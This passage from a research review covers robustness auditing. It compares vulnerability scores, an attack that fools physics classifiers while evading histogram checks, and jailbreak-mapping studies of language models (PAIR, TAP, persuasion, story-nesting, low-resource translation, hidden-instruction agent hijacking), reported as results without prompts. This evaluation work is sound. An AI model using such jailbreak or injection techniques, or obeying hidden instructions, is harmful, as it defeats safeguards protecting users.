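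The other two models had τ values of 0.28 and 0.43, and the same test would flag about 83% of their robust images. One of them had the highest clean accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 models and the third-highest robust accuracy, so an auditor could not tell from either accuracy that the logit margin is unreliable. In a model with high consistency, the logit margins reflected differences in distance between classes, but in a model with low consistency, the agreement between margin and distance varied greatly from class to class. Using that model's logit margins to map its weak classes would therefore be misleading.

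Ngnawé and colleagues partly corrected this by training a small extra network to predict boundary distance from a model's internal features, using 5,000 training images whose distances they had estimated. With it, τ rose from 0.28 to 0.57 for one model and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. They also warn that very long training may weaken margin consistency, because it pushes all the images in a class toward the same internal representation.

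The results may not extend to models without adversarial training. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to images of lung tumours, describes boundary distance as uninformative in such models. If an attacker can flip the model's prediction on nearly every input with a tiny change, ranking the inputs has little practical use.

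### Learning which inputs are easy to attack

In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023), Raina and Gales trained a program to recognise weak inputs across models. They ran a one-step attack on three ordinary image classifiers and called an image attackable if a change of less than 0.05 flipped its classification. For each classifier, they trained a small network to predict whether an image was attackable from the classifier's internal representation of it. They averaged the three networks' predictions and tested the average on new images and a fourth classifier that none of the networks had seen.

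The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that are attackable with the share of attackable images that the program flags. A perfect score is 1. "Confidence" means flagging the images on which the fourth classifier is least confident.

| Images to find | CIFAR-10, learned | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-100, learned | CIFAR-100, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable in the fourth classifier | 0.683 | 0.693 | 0.874 | 0.845 |
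| Attackable in all four | 0.682 | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.792 |
| Attackable only in the fourth | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The high scores are less impressive than they look, because flagging every image gives an F1 of 0.86 if 75% of images are attackable. The predictor also beats the classifier's own confidence only slightly on CIFAR-100, and not at all on CIFAR-10 when the task is to find every attackable image.

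Neither method could find the images on which only the fourth classifier was weak. Such images are rare, which lowers the F1 of any method, but the predictor also has no information about that classifier. This is a serious limitation before a release, because a developer can already learn about weaknesses shared with older models by attacking those models. The new audit has to find the blind spots that Crawford and colleagues describe, which are particular to one set of weights.

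Raina and Gales also tested whether the predictor works for an attack it was not trained on. The sizes of the changes needed by the one-step attack and by projected gradient descent had a correlation of at least 0.84. The predictor's F1 for images attackable in all four classifiers was 0.777 on CIFAR-10 and 0.893 on CIFAR-100. For robust images, its F1 was only 0.048 and 0.233, though this was still better than using confidence. Auditors would most like to identify robust images in advance so that they could skip attacking them. The thresholds changed with the attack, so part of the difference between the two tests may come from how common each kind of image was.

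### Predicting how long an attack will take

Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, studied attacks that make a pedestrian disappear from the output of an object detector, a model that locates and labels things in an image. Their score, Quad-CLEVER, needs no training on earlier attacks. It starts from the margin

g = log(confidence that a person is there) − log(detection threshold)

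The program calculates b, the steepness with which g falls in the most damaging direction, and κ, the curvature in that direction. It then estimates how far the image must move before g reaches zero:

distance ≈ 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg))

With a confidence of 0.68 and a threshold of 0.25, g is about 1. If b = 2 and κ = 0, the estimate is g/b = 0.5, which is the linear approximation Nanda and colleagues used. If κ = 1, the slope flattens and the estimate rises to 0.59. If κ is greater than 2, the approximated margin never reaches zero, and the formula gives no distance. In an image with several people, the program takes the smallest estimate because the attack succeeds once any one of them disappears.

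Xu and colleagues compared this score with the number of steps that two attacks needed against the detector YOLOv8s on two sets of street scenes. The correlations were 0.975 and 0.922 for projected gradient descent. With small steps, the step count probably approximates the distance itself, which would explain the strong agreement. The correlations were 0.607 and 0.701 for TOG, an attack designed for object detectors. Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker result partly to interactions between overlapping detections, which the score leaves out because it is based on one person at a time.

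The score therefore also works for a second attack, though less accurately. An auditor would recalculate it for each new detector, but Xu and colleagues tested only one type of detector, so its accuracy on other types is unknown. The score also requires white-box access, unlike GREAT Score.

### Fewer attacks

Supporters of attacking can reply that all these scores depend on attacks for their credibility. Ngnawé and colleagues used an attack to test margin consistency, Raina and Gales used one to label their training data, and Xu and colleagues used two to show that their score predicts effort. Shah and colleagues avoided attacks when choosing the temperature, but as evidence that their score works, they cited its agreement with RobustBench, which ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack. The same is true for language models. Li, Chen and Ho (2026), in *GRE Score*, used synthetic prompts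 to measure the margin in scores for refusing a request. They validated their ranking of eight models against one based on attacks, and reported that their method was 5 to 8 times faster.

Once an auditor has checked a vulnerability score on a particular model, using the score can save a lot of work. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random images, used the results to set a threshold on the logit margin, and applied that threshold to the full test set of 10,000. On models with high margin consistency, this gave accurate estimates of robust accuracy with a twentieth of the attacks. They propose using the logit margin to choose which inputs to test with a stronger attack or formal verification, and state that the margin does not itself certify robustness.

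Xu and colleagues also use their score to set how many steps an attack takes on each image, giving more to images that look hard to attack. On one dataset, this let projected gradient descent reach the same success rate with about 11 fewer steps per image. In the other three combinations of attack and dataset, it saved between two and three steps.

To map weak groups, the auditor should draw the attacked sample from every group, since a score can be accurate overall but unreliable for one of them. The sample should also include inputs that the score rates as safe, or the map will omit any of those that are actually weak. The auditor has to repeat this check whenever the developer retrains the model, because the relationship between score and distance may change.

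## Whether attacks find failures that standard checks miss: a particle physics test

Particle physicists train many of their classifiers on simulated collisions, because real ones come without labels. Before relying on a classifier, they check that the simulated data match real data. Bechtle and colleagues designed an attack, CONSERVAttack, that alters simulated data in ways these checks should not detect, and they count how many of the classifier's answers change. This directly tests whether an attack can expose failures that routine checks miss. But these checks differ somewhat from the standard audits described earlier, because they compare the inputs in two datasets and do not break down a classifier's errors by group.

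### What physicists check

An event is the record of one collision, described by features such as the momentum and direction of the outgoing particles. The classifier separates signal, the process the physicists are looking for, from background, which is everything that resembles it. Physicists usually compare simulated with real events by plotting a histogram of each feature and calculating the linear correlation between each pair.

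*Evidence for the Higgs-boson Yukawa coupling to tau leptons* (2015), from the ATLAS experiment at CERN, is a typical case. The physicists found that their models described all the input distributions well, which gave them confidence in the classifier's inputs. Some analyses go further. For *Measurements of Higgs boson production in the decay channel* (2022), physicists at CMS, another CERN experiment, also tested two-dimensional histograms of every pair of features. The model generally agreed with the data to within 5–10%, and they allowed for errors of 10–15%.

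To avoid biasing the result, physicists usually settle their method before looking at real data in the signal region, where they expect the signal to appear. Until then, they can compare simulation with data only in control regions, which contain little signal. *Search for flavour-changing neutral-current couplings between the top quark and the Higgs* (2024), for example, checked its network's inputs using only events that the network scored below 0.5. Such a check would miss a mismatch confined to the signal region.

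### A difference that no histogram shows

Even a complete set of histograms and correlations can miss a difference between two datasets. Suppose each event has three features, and each feature is either +1 or −1:

| Signal | Background |
|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | (−1, +1, +1) |
| (+1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, −1) |
| (−1, +1, −1) | (+1, +1, −1) |
| (−1, −1, +1) | (+1, −1, +1) |

In both columns, every feature is +1 half the time and every pair of features is uncorrelated. The two-dimensional histograms also match, because each combination of two values occurs exactly once. But the product of the three features is always +1 for signal and −1 for background, so a network that learns the product classifies every event correctly.

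Suppose an attacker reverses the first feature of every signal event. The four signal events become the four background events, so all the network's answers change and the fooling ratio (the share of changed answers) is 1. The histograms and correlations stay the same.

### How the attack works

An earlier attack from the same research project preserved only the histograms. In *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025) replaced some of an event's features with random values drawn from those features' histograms, repeating this until the classifier's answer changed. These replacements pushed the correlations between the altered features towards zero, so a physicist who checked correlations would notice the change.

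CONSERVAttack monitors both. It works on a whole dataset at once:

1. For each event, use the signs of the loss gradient to choose the direction in which to move each feature, as in projected gradient descent.
2. List candidate changes of increasing size in that direction.
3. For each candidate, calculate how much it would alter the feature's histogram and the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between all pairs of features.
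4. Keep the candidate that alters them least. If every candidate exceeds a set limit, leave the feature alone.
5. Repeat for ten rounds, skipping events that already fool the classifier.

The measure for histograms is the Jensen–Shannon distance. If p and q are the shares of events in each bin before and after the change, and m is the average of the two, then

D_JS = √( [D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)] / 2 ), where D(p‖m) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ)

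The distance is zero if the histograms are identical. For correlations, the measure is

Δ_F = ‖C_adv − C_clean‖ / ‖C_clean‖

where C_clean and C_adv are the correlation matrices before and after the change, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If two features have a correlation of 0.5 and the attack lowers it to 0.3, Δ_F is about 0.18. The program chooses the candidate with the lowest value of α·D_JS + β·Δ_F. On the Higgs task, α was 4 and β was 1.

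Unlike projected gradient descent, CONSERVAttack does not limit how much a single event can be perturbed. It can change one event a great deal if changes to other events balance this out in the histograms.

### Results over ten runs

Bechtle and colleagues tested neural networks on two tasks. The first was to separate Higgs bosons from background in data from a public competition. The second, jet tagging, was to distinguish sprays of particles (jets) produced by pairs of top quarks from those produced by pairs of W bosons. For each task, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and attacked each one.

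| | Higgs | Jet tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Features per event | 30 | 87 |
| Average fooling ratio | 0.89 | 0.675 |
| D_JS | below 0.02 in nine of ten runs | 0.045 on average |
| Δ_F | below 0.2 | 0.182 on average |

The attack therefore changed most of the networks' answers, but it is less clear whether physicists would have noticed the changes to the data. Bechtle and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure has a threshold for statistical significance, and they rely partly on inspecting the plots.

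If the only change to a histogram were events moving from one half to an equal other half, a D_JS of 0.02 would mean that about 2.8% of all events had moved. Two samples of 500 events typically differ by about 3 percentage points by chance, so nobody would notice the shift. With 50,000 events in each sample, chance differences are about 0.3 points and the shift would stand out. Physicists might still accept it, because it changes each half by less than 6%, and the CMS analysis allowed for errors of 10–15%. The jet-tagging result is harder to call invisible, because its D_JS of 0.045 corresponds to a shift of about 6.4% of all events, or nearly 13% of each half.

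Bechtle and colleagues also tried a stricter constraint, distance correlation, which detects non-linear as well as linear relationships between two features. It is so slow to compute that they attacked only 1,000 test events. The fooling ratio was noticeably lower than with linear correlations on equally small samples, so the better check does make changes harder to hide. Distance correlation would still miss the three-feature example above, because every pair of features in it is independent.

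In another variant, closer to how physicists work, the program had to preserve histograms and correlations only in a control region and could change events in the signal region freely. Almost every answer in the signal region changed, and the fooling ratio for the whole dataset was nearly 0.8. The signal-region result is unsurprising because the attack was unrestricted there, but physicists also can't rule out a mismatch in that region until they look at its real data.

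### Is a fooled event a mistake?

These fooling ratios may include cases where the classifier made no real mistake. In the study's toy dataset, signal events form a disc in the centre of a plane, and background events form a ring around it. The attack moved many background events from the ring into the centre and fooled the classifier on 35.4% of them, but any good classifier would call an event in the centre signal.

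A small limit on how much each event can be changed would justify keeping its original label, as it does for photographs. Without that limit, the label "background" is justified only if real background events could appear in the centre. The fooling ratio of 0.89 is therefore better evidence of how wrong the simulation could be and still pass the checks than of a flaw in the classifier.

*Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (Flek, Jungs and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, added the missing limit by letting each feature move by at most three times its measurement uncertainty. The study set this uncertainty at 2% for a particle's momentum across the beam and 0.1% for its angles. The fooling ratio was only 2–3% on three tasks. In one of them, separating top-quark pairs from W pairs, the attack reduced the share of signal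 events the classifier kept from 60.0% to 58.0% at a fixed rate of background rejection. A simple rule based on fixed thresholds kept 39.4% both before and after the attack, so it was more stable but much less useful.

Most of the events that flipped were close to the classifier's decision threshold. A second network, trained to tell the altered events from the originals, did no better than guessing. These changes were therefore much harder to detect than those in the first study, but they also did much less damage.

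The two studies used different attacks and mostly different tasks, so the tighter limit may not explain the whole drop from 89% to 2–3%. A simulation can also be wrong for reasons other than measurement error. The theory of how quarks turn into jets is approximate, and errors in it could move events farther than the detector's uncertainty would.

### Two repairs

No adversary is trying to fool a particle detector, but Bechtle and colleagues still tested repairs because a more robust classifier would lower their estimate of how badly an unknown simulation error could mislead it. They tested the repairs with transferred attacks, which they built against one network and applied to others with the same design but different weights. They argue that these are more realistic than direct attacks, because simulation errors can't depend on the weights of a network trained later. They also found it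 very hard to make a network robust to direct attacks.

On the Higgs task, transferred attacks changed about 70% of the original networks' answers, an average raised slightly by including each network's own attack. The first repair was adversarial training. In each of ten rounds, the researchers attacked the original network with new random settings, added the altered events to the training data, and trained again. The share of answers changed, called the fooling ratio, fell to about 20% on average across the rounds, and to about 15% using each network's best round. These attacks were made using the original networks, so the result does not show how well the retrained networks would withstand attacks designed against the retrained versions.

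The second repair was a detector, a separate network trained to tell altered events from clean ones. Removing the events it flagged reduced the fooling ratio to between 0.05 and 0.08. If 70% of events fooled the classifier beforehand, the detector must have caught roughly nine in ten of those. But Bechtle and colleagues did not test it against attacks designed to fool both the detector and the classifier at once.

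A detector can also discard good data. On the toy dataset, the detector caught 56.8% of the altered events but wrongly flagged 21.2% of the clean ones. Bechtle and colleagues expect adversarial training to reduce accuracy mainly when a network already has plenty of data. When they cut the Higgs training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000, adding altered events raised the area under the ROC curve, a standard performance measure, by about one percentage point on clean data.

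The detector's success also weakens the claim that the altered events are undetectable. Physicists could train a similar network to tell simulated events from real ones in a control region. If it did better than guessing, they would know that the simulation was wrong in some way the histograms had not shown. This check can be done without an attack, though it would miss a mismatch confined to the signal region.

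### Clean events that look attacked

CONSERVAttack produces one fooling ratio for a whole dataset, and Bechtle and colleagues do not break it down by type of event. Their nearest approach to a map of a vulnerable subset comes from the detector's mistakes. They trained ten detectors for the jet-tagging task and counted how many of them wrongly flagged each clean event. If each detector flags a share p of N clean events independently, the expected number of events flagged exactly k times is

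E_k = N · C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k detectors out of ten. With 10,000 clean events and p = 5%, for example, about 105 events should be flagged exactly three times. In the experiment, significantly more events than expected were flagged two, three or four times. Bechtle and colleagues conclude that some clean events consistently look adversarial to the detectors and may share properties with attacked ones.

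The test establishes less than this, because the formula assumes that every clean event is equally likely to be flagged. Some events are bound to lie closer to a detector's boundary than others, and this alone would produce repeated flags. The significant excess also stops at four detectors out of ten, so the test did not identify a group of events that most detectors flag.

A detector's flag doesn't mean the original classifier gets the event wrong, either. To turn the flagged events into a vulnerability map, an auditor would have to find what they have in common, such as an unusual mass or number of particles, and then measure whether the classifier is easier to fool on new events of that kind.

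### Tests on real events

Bechtle and colleagues also ran the jet-tagging detectors on real collisions that CMS recorded in 2012. Even with a strict threshold, the detectors accepted about 80% of both real and simulated events, although the results for real events varied more from one detector to another. If real events differed from simulated ones in the way attacked events do, the detectors should have flagged more of the real ones.

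This is the study's best evidence on whether such failures occur naturally, and it suggests that they mostly do not. Bechtle and colleagues infer that events resembling attacks probably can't fully explain why classifiers trained on simulations do worse on real data. But the detectors had learned to recognise only the changes that CONSERVAttack makes, so they might miss other mismatches between simulated and real data. Real events also have no labels, so the test could not measure how often the classifier got them wrong.

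Attacking real events can show which individual classifications are fragile. *MiniFool* (Flek, Janik and colleagues, 2025) attacked seven events that IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, had identified as probable tau neutrinos. The attack weighs each change to an event against the measurement uncertainty, which the paper puts at about 10% of each recorded signal. One event changed class at this level, while the other six changed only when the assumed uncertainty was about ten times as large. In simulations, events that the network had misclassified typically changed class as easily as the fragile one.

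The fragile event may therefore be a different kind of neutrino. The IceCube team expected an average of 0.5 background events among its candidates, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one. Nobody knows what the event really was, but the attack identified a specific answer to doubt, which comparing histograms could not have done.

### Can one attack give an upper bound?

Stein (2023), in *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training*, objects that nature and simulations operate independently of the network, so it is unrealistic to expect every error in a simulation to point in the direction that harms the classifier most. Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, had conceded the same point when they compared their attack to an imaginary demon that interferes between a collision and its measurement. In their simulated search for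 a new signal, the attack reduced the statistical significance of a discovery by about 25%, while the histograms in the control region still agreed.

Attacks may still have something in common with real errors. In *A modern framework for jet tagger development* (2023), adversarial training made a classifier's results on simulated and real CMS data agree much better. *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (2026) describes a newer CMS classifier that uses adversarial training to guard against errors in the simulation.

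Bechtle and colleagues propose an upper bound on the uncertainty that unknown simulation errors could add to a result. The bound is the fooling ratio that remains after the detector has removed suspicious events. They do not argue that nature behaves like their attack. If the bound is no larger than the uncertainties physicists already allow for, and the detector flags similar shares of real and simulated events, they would add no further uncertainty to the result.

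A single attack can't supply such a bound. Let F_max be the highest fooling ratio that any change permitted by the checks could cause. Then

F_attack ≤ F_max and F_nature ≤ F_max

but neither inequality makes F_nature smaller than F_attack. As Nachman and Shimmin put it, an attack gives only "a lower bound for the upper bound". CONSERVAttack probably does not reach the maximum, since it picks the least visible candidate at each step instead of the most damaging one, and Bechtle and colleagues expect that better settings would make it stronger. The figure of 0.05 to 0.08 is even less secure as a bound, because it assumes that any real mismatch would resemble the attacks the detector was trained on.

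A strong attack will probably do more harm than undirected simulation errors of the same size, so its result can still be a cautious estimate of the harm from those errors. Flek, Jungs and colleagues describe their result as an envelope within an assumed model of the uncertainties, and say that it does not imply an actual bias in nature.

Physicists would also have to convert the fooling ratio into an effect on the quantity they are measuring. Suppose a classifier accepts 100 of 10,000 background events. If 5% of background events flip from rejected to accepted, the accepted background rises from 100 to 600, which could hide a small signal. If 5% of 100 signal events flip from accepted to rejected, the experiment loses five events. The fooling ratio is 5% in both cases, so comparing it directly with a 5% uncertainty on the measurement could be badly misleading.

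## Whether another attack, model or sample would give the same map

In the particle physics study, attacks built against one network also fooled networks with the same design but different weights, so some weaknesses don't depend on one particular set of weights. A developer who wants to act on a vulnerability map also needs to know whether the weaknesses stay in the same places. Another attack might pick out different groups of inputs, and retraining might change which groups are weak. A group can also look weak only because of which inputs were in the test set.

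### Do two attacks agree on which groups are weak?

Nanda and colleagues compared their methods by the sign of σ, which is negative for groups that are less robust than the rest. They could calculate exact distances only for a linear model, so they used those as the reference for each method:

| Comparison | Groups with the same sign |
|---|---|
| DeepFool and exact distances | 125 of 151 (83%) |
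| Carlini and Wagner's attack and exact distances | 125 of 151 (83%) |
| Randomized smoothing and exact distances | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| The two attacks, on five deep networks | 708 of 755 (94%) |

Agreement in sign is a weak test. If two methods assigned signs by coin toss, they would agree on about half the groups, and if each labelled a random 70% of groups weak, they would agree on 58%. The sign also ignores size, so scores of −0.01 and −0.60 count as agreement while −0.01 and +0.01 don't. The exact σ was on average 0.17 higher than DeepFool's, with a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the two could differ a lot even where the signs matched. A developer who can repair only the worst few groups needs methods that agree on the order of the groups, and these figures don't show that they do.

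The 83% for DeepFool is also lower than it should be. Its formula gives the exact distance for a linear model, so the signs should have matched almost everywhere if the attack ran on that same model. Randomized smoothing agreed with the attacks on about 80% of the groups in Adience and 73% in UTKFace, but on only 54% in CIFAR-100, which is close to chance.

The two attacks agreed far more often with each other, but both search for the smallest change as measured by straight-line distance. An attack that limits how much each pixel can change, or one that draws stubble on a face, might rank the groups differently. Both attacks also used the same test images, so if a group looked weak only because its few test images happened to be difficult, both would show the same false weakness.

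Attacks on language models can disagree much more. On GPT-OSS-20B, with the same grid and the same number of queries, Munshi and colleagues found these results:

| Attack | Filled cells | Vulnerable cells | Share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 227 | 146 | 64.3% |
| TAP | 160 | 68 | 42.5% |
| PAIR | 395 | 73 | 18.5% |

Munshi and colleagues take the high share for MAP-Elites as a sign that it concentrates on the most informative regions. A developer who ran only PAIR would conclude that most of the map was safe, while one who ran only MAP-Elites would conclude that most of it was vulnerable. The totals don't show whether PAIR's 73 vulnerable cells were among the 146 that MAP-Elites found.

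Which model is weaker can depend on the attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small models with 50 harmful requests. According to a judge based on Qwen3-30B, prompts using persuasion techniques worked on 100% of the requests against Vicuna-7B and 36% against Qwen3-8B. DeepInception, which hides the request in a layered science-fiction story, worked on 32% against Vicuna-7B and 50% against Qwen3-8B. With only 50 requests, this reversal could be due to chance.

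The choice of judge affected the results more than the choice of attack. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong was the most successful of the eight attacks when a program looked for refusal phrases (96.0%), but the least successful when Qwen3 was the judge (2.7%). In 31 of 50 responses that Nguyen and colleagues checked, Vicuna-7B had only translated the request back into English. An auditor who relied on refusal phrases would have marked rare languages as the area where the model was weakest.

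### Which weak groups recur in other classifiers?

In the UTKFace audit, some groups, such as people aged 40 to 60 and people labelled Black, were weak in every network, while others were weak only in some. If a group is weak in networks of several designs, the cause is probably the data. The same may be true of "cat" in CIFAR-10, which Shah and colleagues found to be the weakest class in 13 of 17 models. The developer can expect such a weakness to return after retraining on the same data. For the groups that varied, a map of one network is a poor guide to whether they will be weak in another.

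The map also changes during training. With DeepFool, 84% of the group scores had the same sign after one pass through the data as at the end of training. Halfway through, 89% did, so an auditor who drew the map then would have given about one group in nine the wrong sign for the finished model.

Changing a model's architecture can affect some classes much more than others. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports on an attack that tries to make models classify an image of something else as a chosen class. When the chosen class was "bicycle", the attack succeeded 85% to 97% of the time on all seven CIFAR-100 models. When it was "road", the attack succeeded 15% to 27% of the time on five convolutional networks, but 87% to 93% on two transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the classes an attacker can imitate, not the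 inputs whose predictions are easiest to change.

### Does the weakness come from the data or the weights?

Crawford and colleagues measured how many successful attacks depend on one network's weights. They attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10, then ran the altered images through four copies trained from different random starting points. If the copies' average output hardly changed, the attack had exploited a blind spot of the original network. It had exploited a pattern in the data if the average output changed about as much as it does between an ordinary image of the original class and one of the class the attacker was aiming for.

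The table counts an attack as specific to one network if the change was less than a tenth of that normal difference between classes. Budgets are in brightness levels out of 255:

| Budget | Ordinary network: robust accuracy | Ordinary network: specific attacks | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained: specific attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
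| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Adversarial examples therefore come from both the data and the weights, and the balance depends on the budget and the cut-off. With a cut-off of a hundredth instead of a tenth, the specific share at a budget of 1 falls from 64.3% to 23.1%.

This makes it hard for an auditor to choose a budget, because a useful one must flip some inputs but not others. On the ordinary network, nearly all attacks at a budget of 8 exploit patterns in the data, but they flip almost every image, so every group looks equally weak. At a budget of 1, the groups differ clearly, but up to two thirds of the successful attacks are specific to that network.

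If an attack fails on a copy, a different change to the same image may still fool it. The same groups could therefore be weak in both networks even if no single attack works on both. To find out, an auditor would have to run a new attack on the copy and compare the two maps.

### Retraining a language model on the same data

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares the weak points of 150 small language models with a billion parameters each. For each of 25 sets of pretraining data, the researchers took three models whose pretraining differed only in the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

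Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. A model's vulnerability to a prompt was the share of its coherent answers that a judge did not label as refusals. Chang and colleagues correlated these shares across prompts for pairs of models. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so they corrected for the noise:

corrected r = r / √(ρₐ · ρ_b)

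Here ρₐ and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two models' estimates, calculated by comparing each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. With both reliabilities at 0.95, an observed correlation of 0.76 becomes 0.80.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Same attack template works best |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 27% |
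| Neither | 0.779 | – |

Sharing a pretraining run made models' maps far more alike than sharing the data did. Reusing the seed does not preserve the map either. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run from its original seed on their own hardware, the new models were only slightly more similar to the original than models trained from a different seed.

However, at a correlation of 0.811, much of the map is still the same. The 10% of prompts that most often broke one model were only about 7% less successful against a model from another run on the same data. Some of this agreement arises because nearly all the models refused blunt requests and gave in to the strongest templates. Chang and colleagues therefore removed the average effect of each template and each request, leaving only the effects of particular combinations of the two. The difference in correlation between pairs of models that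 shared a run and pairs that shared only data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Broad features of a map are more likely to stay the same after retraining than details about particular combinations.

The data affected how often a model broke more than where it broke. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in the models' overall rates, though the uncertainty range was wide, from 12% to 70%. Other work also suggests that overall vulnerability is easier to predict than its location. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) predicted how easily a model would break from the known results of models that answered 50 test prompts similarly. Across 79 models, this method identified the most vulnerable quarter well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Helm, Liu and Yang interpret their measure as a general tendency, not a weakness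 in particular categories.

Chang and colleagues tested models much smaller than commercial ones, and an answer could count as a failure without being harmful. It is not known whether large models vary as much between runs, and few developers would pay to pretrain one twice to find out.

### Overlap between grid maps

Munshi and colleagues mapped five more models, with 3,000 queries per run instead of 15,000. They compared the maps by Jaccard similarity, the number of cells in both maps divided by the number in either. If two maps have 150 cells each and share 100, the similarity is 100/200 = 0.5. The values ranged from 0.48 between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.69 between Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Two random sets of 150 cells on a grid of 625 would score about 0.14.

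These figures are less informative about shared weaknesses than they seem, because they count every filled cell, whether or not the model failed there. Every search also used GPT-5-Mini to rewrite prompts and place them on the grid, so the searches would have visited many of the same cells even if the models had no weaknesses in common.

In a separate count of cells where at least one model failed, 28 were vulnerable in all five models and 64 in just one. But the counts for the whole grid add up to 489 cells instead of 625, so the proportions are unreliable. The 12 most widely shared cells also lie on only five rows and five columns, most of them separated by multiples of about a tenth of the scale. GPT-5-Mini probably gave round ratings, which would have concentrated prompts, and therefore failures, in the same few cells for every model.

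### How much do repeated runs differ?

Repeating the same search on the same model can also give very different results. Over three runs, Munshi and colleagues found an average of 146 vulnerable cells on Mistral Large 3, with a standard deviation of 77. Relative to the average, results varied even more for Llama 4 Maverick (128 ± 84) and about as much for Claude Haiku 3.5 (71 ± 37). They were steady for Claude Haiku 4.5 (95 ± 2) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (85 ± 1). Mistral Large 3 averaged about twice as many vulnerable cells as Claude Haiku 3.5, but with three runs each, the difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

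Repeated runs on one model can find a similar number of cells without finding the same ones. To check this, an auditor would compare the cells from each run. The overlap between those runs is also the baseline for judging the overlap between models. If two runs on Mistral Large 3 had a similarity of only 0.5, a similarity of 0.5 between Mistral Large 3 and another model would be no evidence that the two models' weaknesses differ.

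Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, saw similar variation when they searched for ways to hijack a GPT-4o-mini agent through instructions hidden in files and emails. Five runs of one configuration produced 23 alerts, 16 of them in a single run. Across the experiments, 70% to 90% of alerts were false alarms. In another test, 20 parallel runs found four types of attack, and 100 runs found many more examples but no fifth type. More runs can make a count steadier, but they will all miss any attack that the search program can't find.

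*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) mapped four generations of Google's Gemma models with three runs each. For each type of harm, the grid combined six attack strategies with six encodings, giving 36 cells. For copyright violations on Gemma 4, attacks succeeded in 1, 25 and 1 of the 36 cells in the three runs (2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%). An auditor who had only the second run might treat its cells as independent tests and calculate a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 82%, but the other two runs are far outside it. The cells of such a grid are not independent, so the auditor should estimate uncertainty from the variation between whole runs.

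Three runs per model are too few to show that two models differ in overall success rate. In Mitra's study, every run on Gemma 3 had a higher overall success rate than every run on Gemma 2. Six results can be split between two models, three each, in 20 ways, and in two of those, every result for one model is higher than every result for the other. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large by chance) is therefore 2/20 = 0.10. Four runs per model would have allowed a p-value as low as 2/70, or about 0.03.

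### Picking the worst of 41 slices

Suppose an auditor tests 41 slices that have nothing to do with a model's errors, and calls a slice weak if its p-value is below 5%. On average, the auditor will call 41 × 0.05 = 2.05 of them weak. If the tests are independent, the chance of calling at least one weak is 1 − 0.95⁴¹, or about 88%. The slice with the largest measured gap will also tend to look worse than it is, because the auditor picked it for the size of that gap.

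The usual correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of all L slices from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank r for which

p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ q · r / L

It then reports the r slices with the smallest p-values. Under suitable conditions, such as independent tests, this keeps the share of reports that are false at or below q on average. With 41 slices and q = 0.10, if only one slice passes, its p-value must be at most about 0.0024.

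Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose another check, called JANUS. They tested it on ordinary errors, but an auditor could count successful attacks instead of wrong answers. It works as follows:

1. Fix a list of yes/no properties, such as "the question is long", before looking at the errors. Split the examples into a discovery set and a held-out set.
2. On the discovery set, calculate the gap for each property, which is the error rate of examples with the property minus the rate of those without it.
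3. Shuffle the yes/no labels across examples to create decoys, which have no real connection to the errors, and calculate their gaps too.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false findings is 10% or less.
5. Measure the selected properties again on the held-out set. Report a property only if its gap has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

For a threshold τ, the estimate in step 4 is

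estimated false share = (L / K) · D(τ) / R(τ)

where L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and R(τ) and D(τ) the numbers of each whose gaps reach the threshold. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a threshold that five properties and one decoy reach gives 0.41/5 = 8.2%, which is low enough. If only four properties reach it, the estimate is 10.25% and the threshold fails.

### What JANUS confirmed and what it could miss

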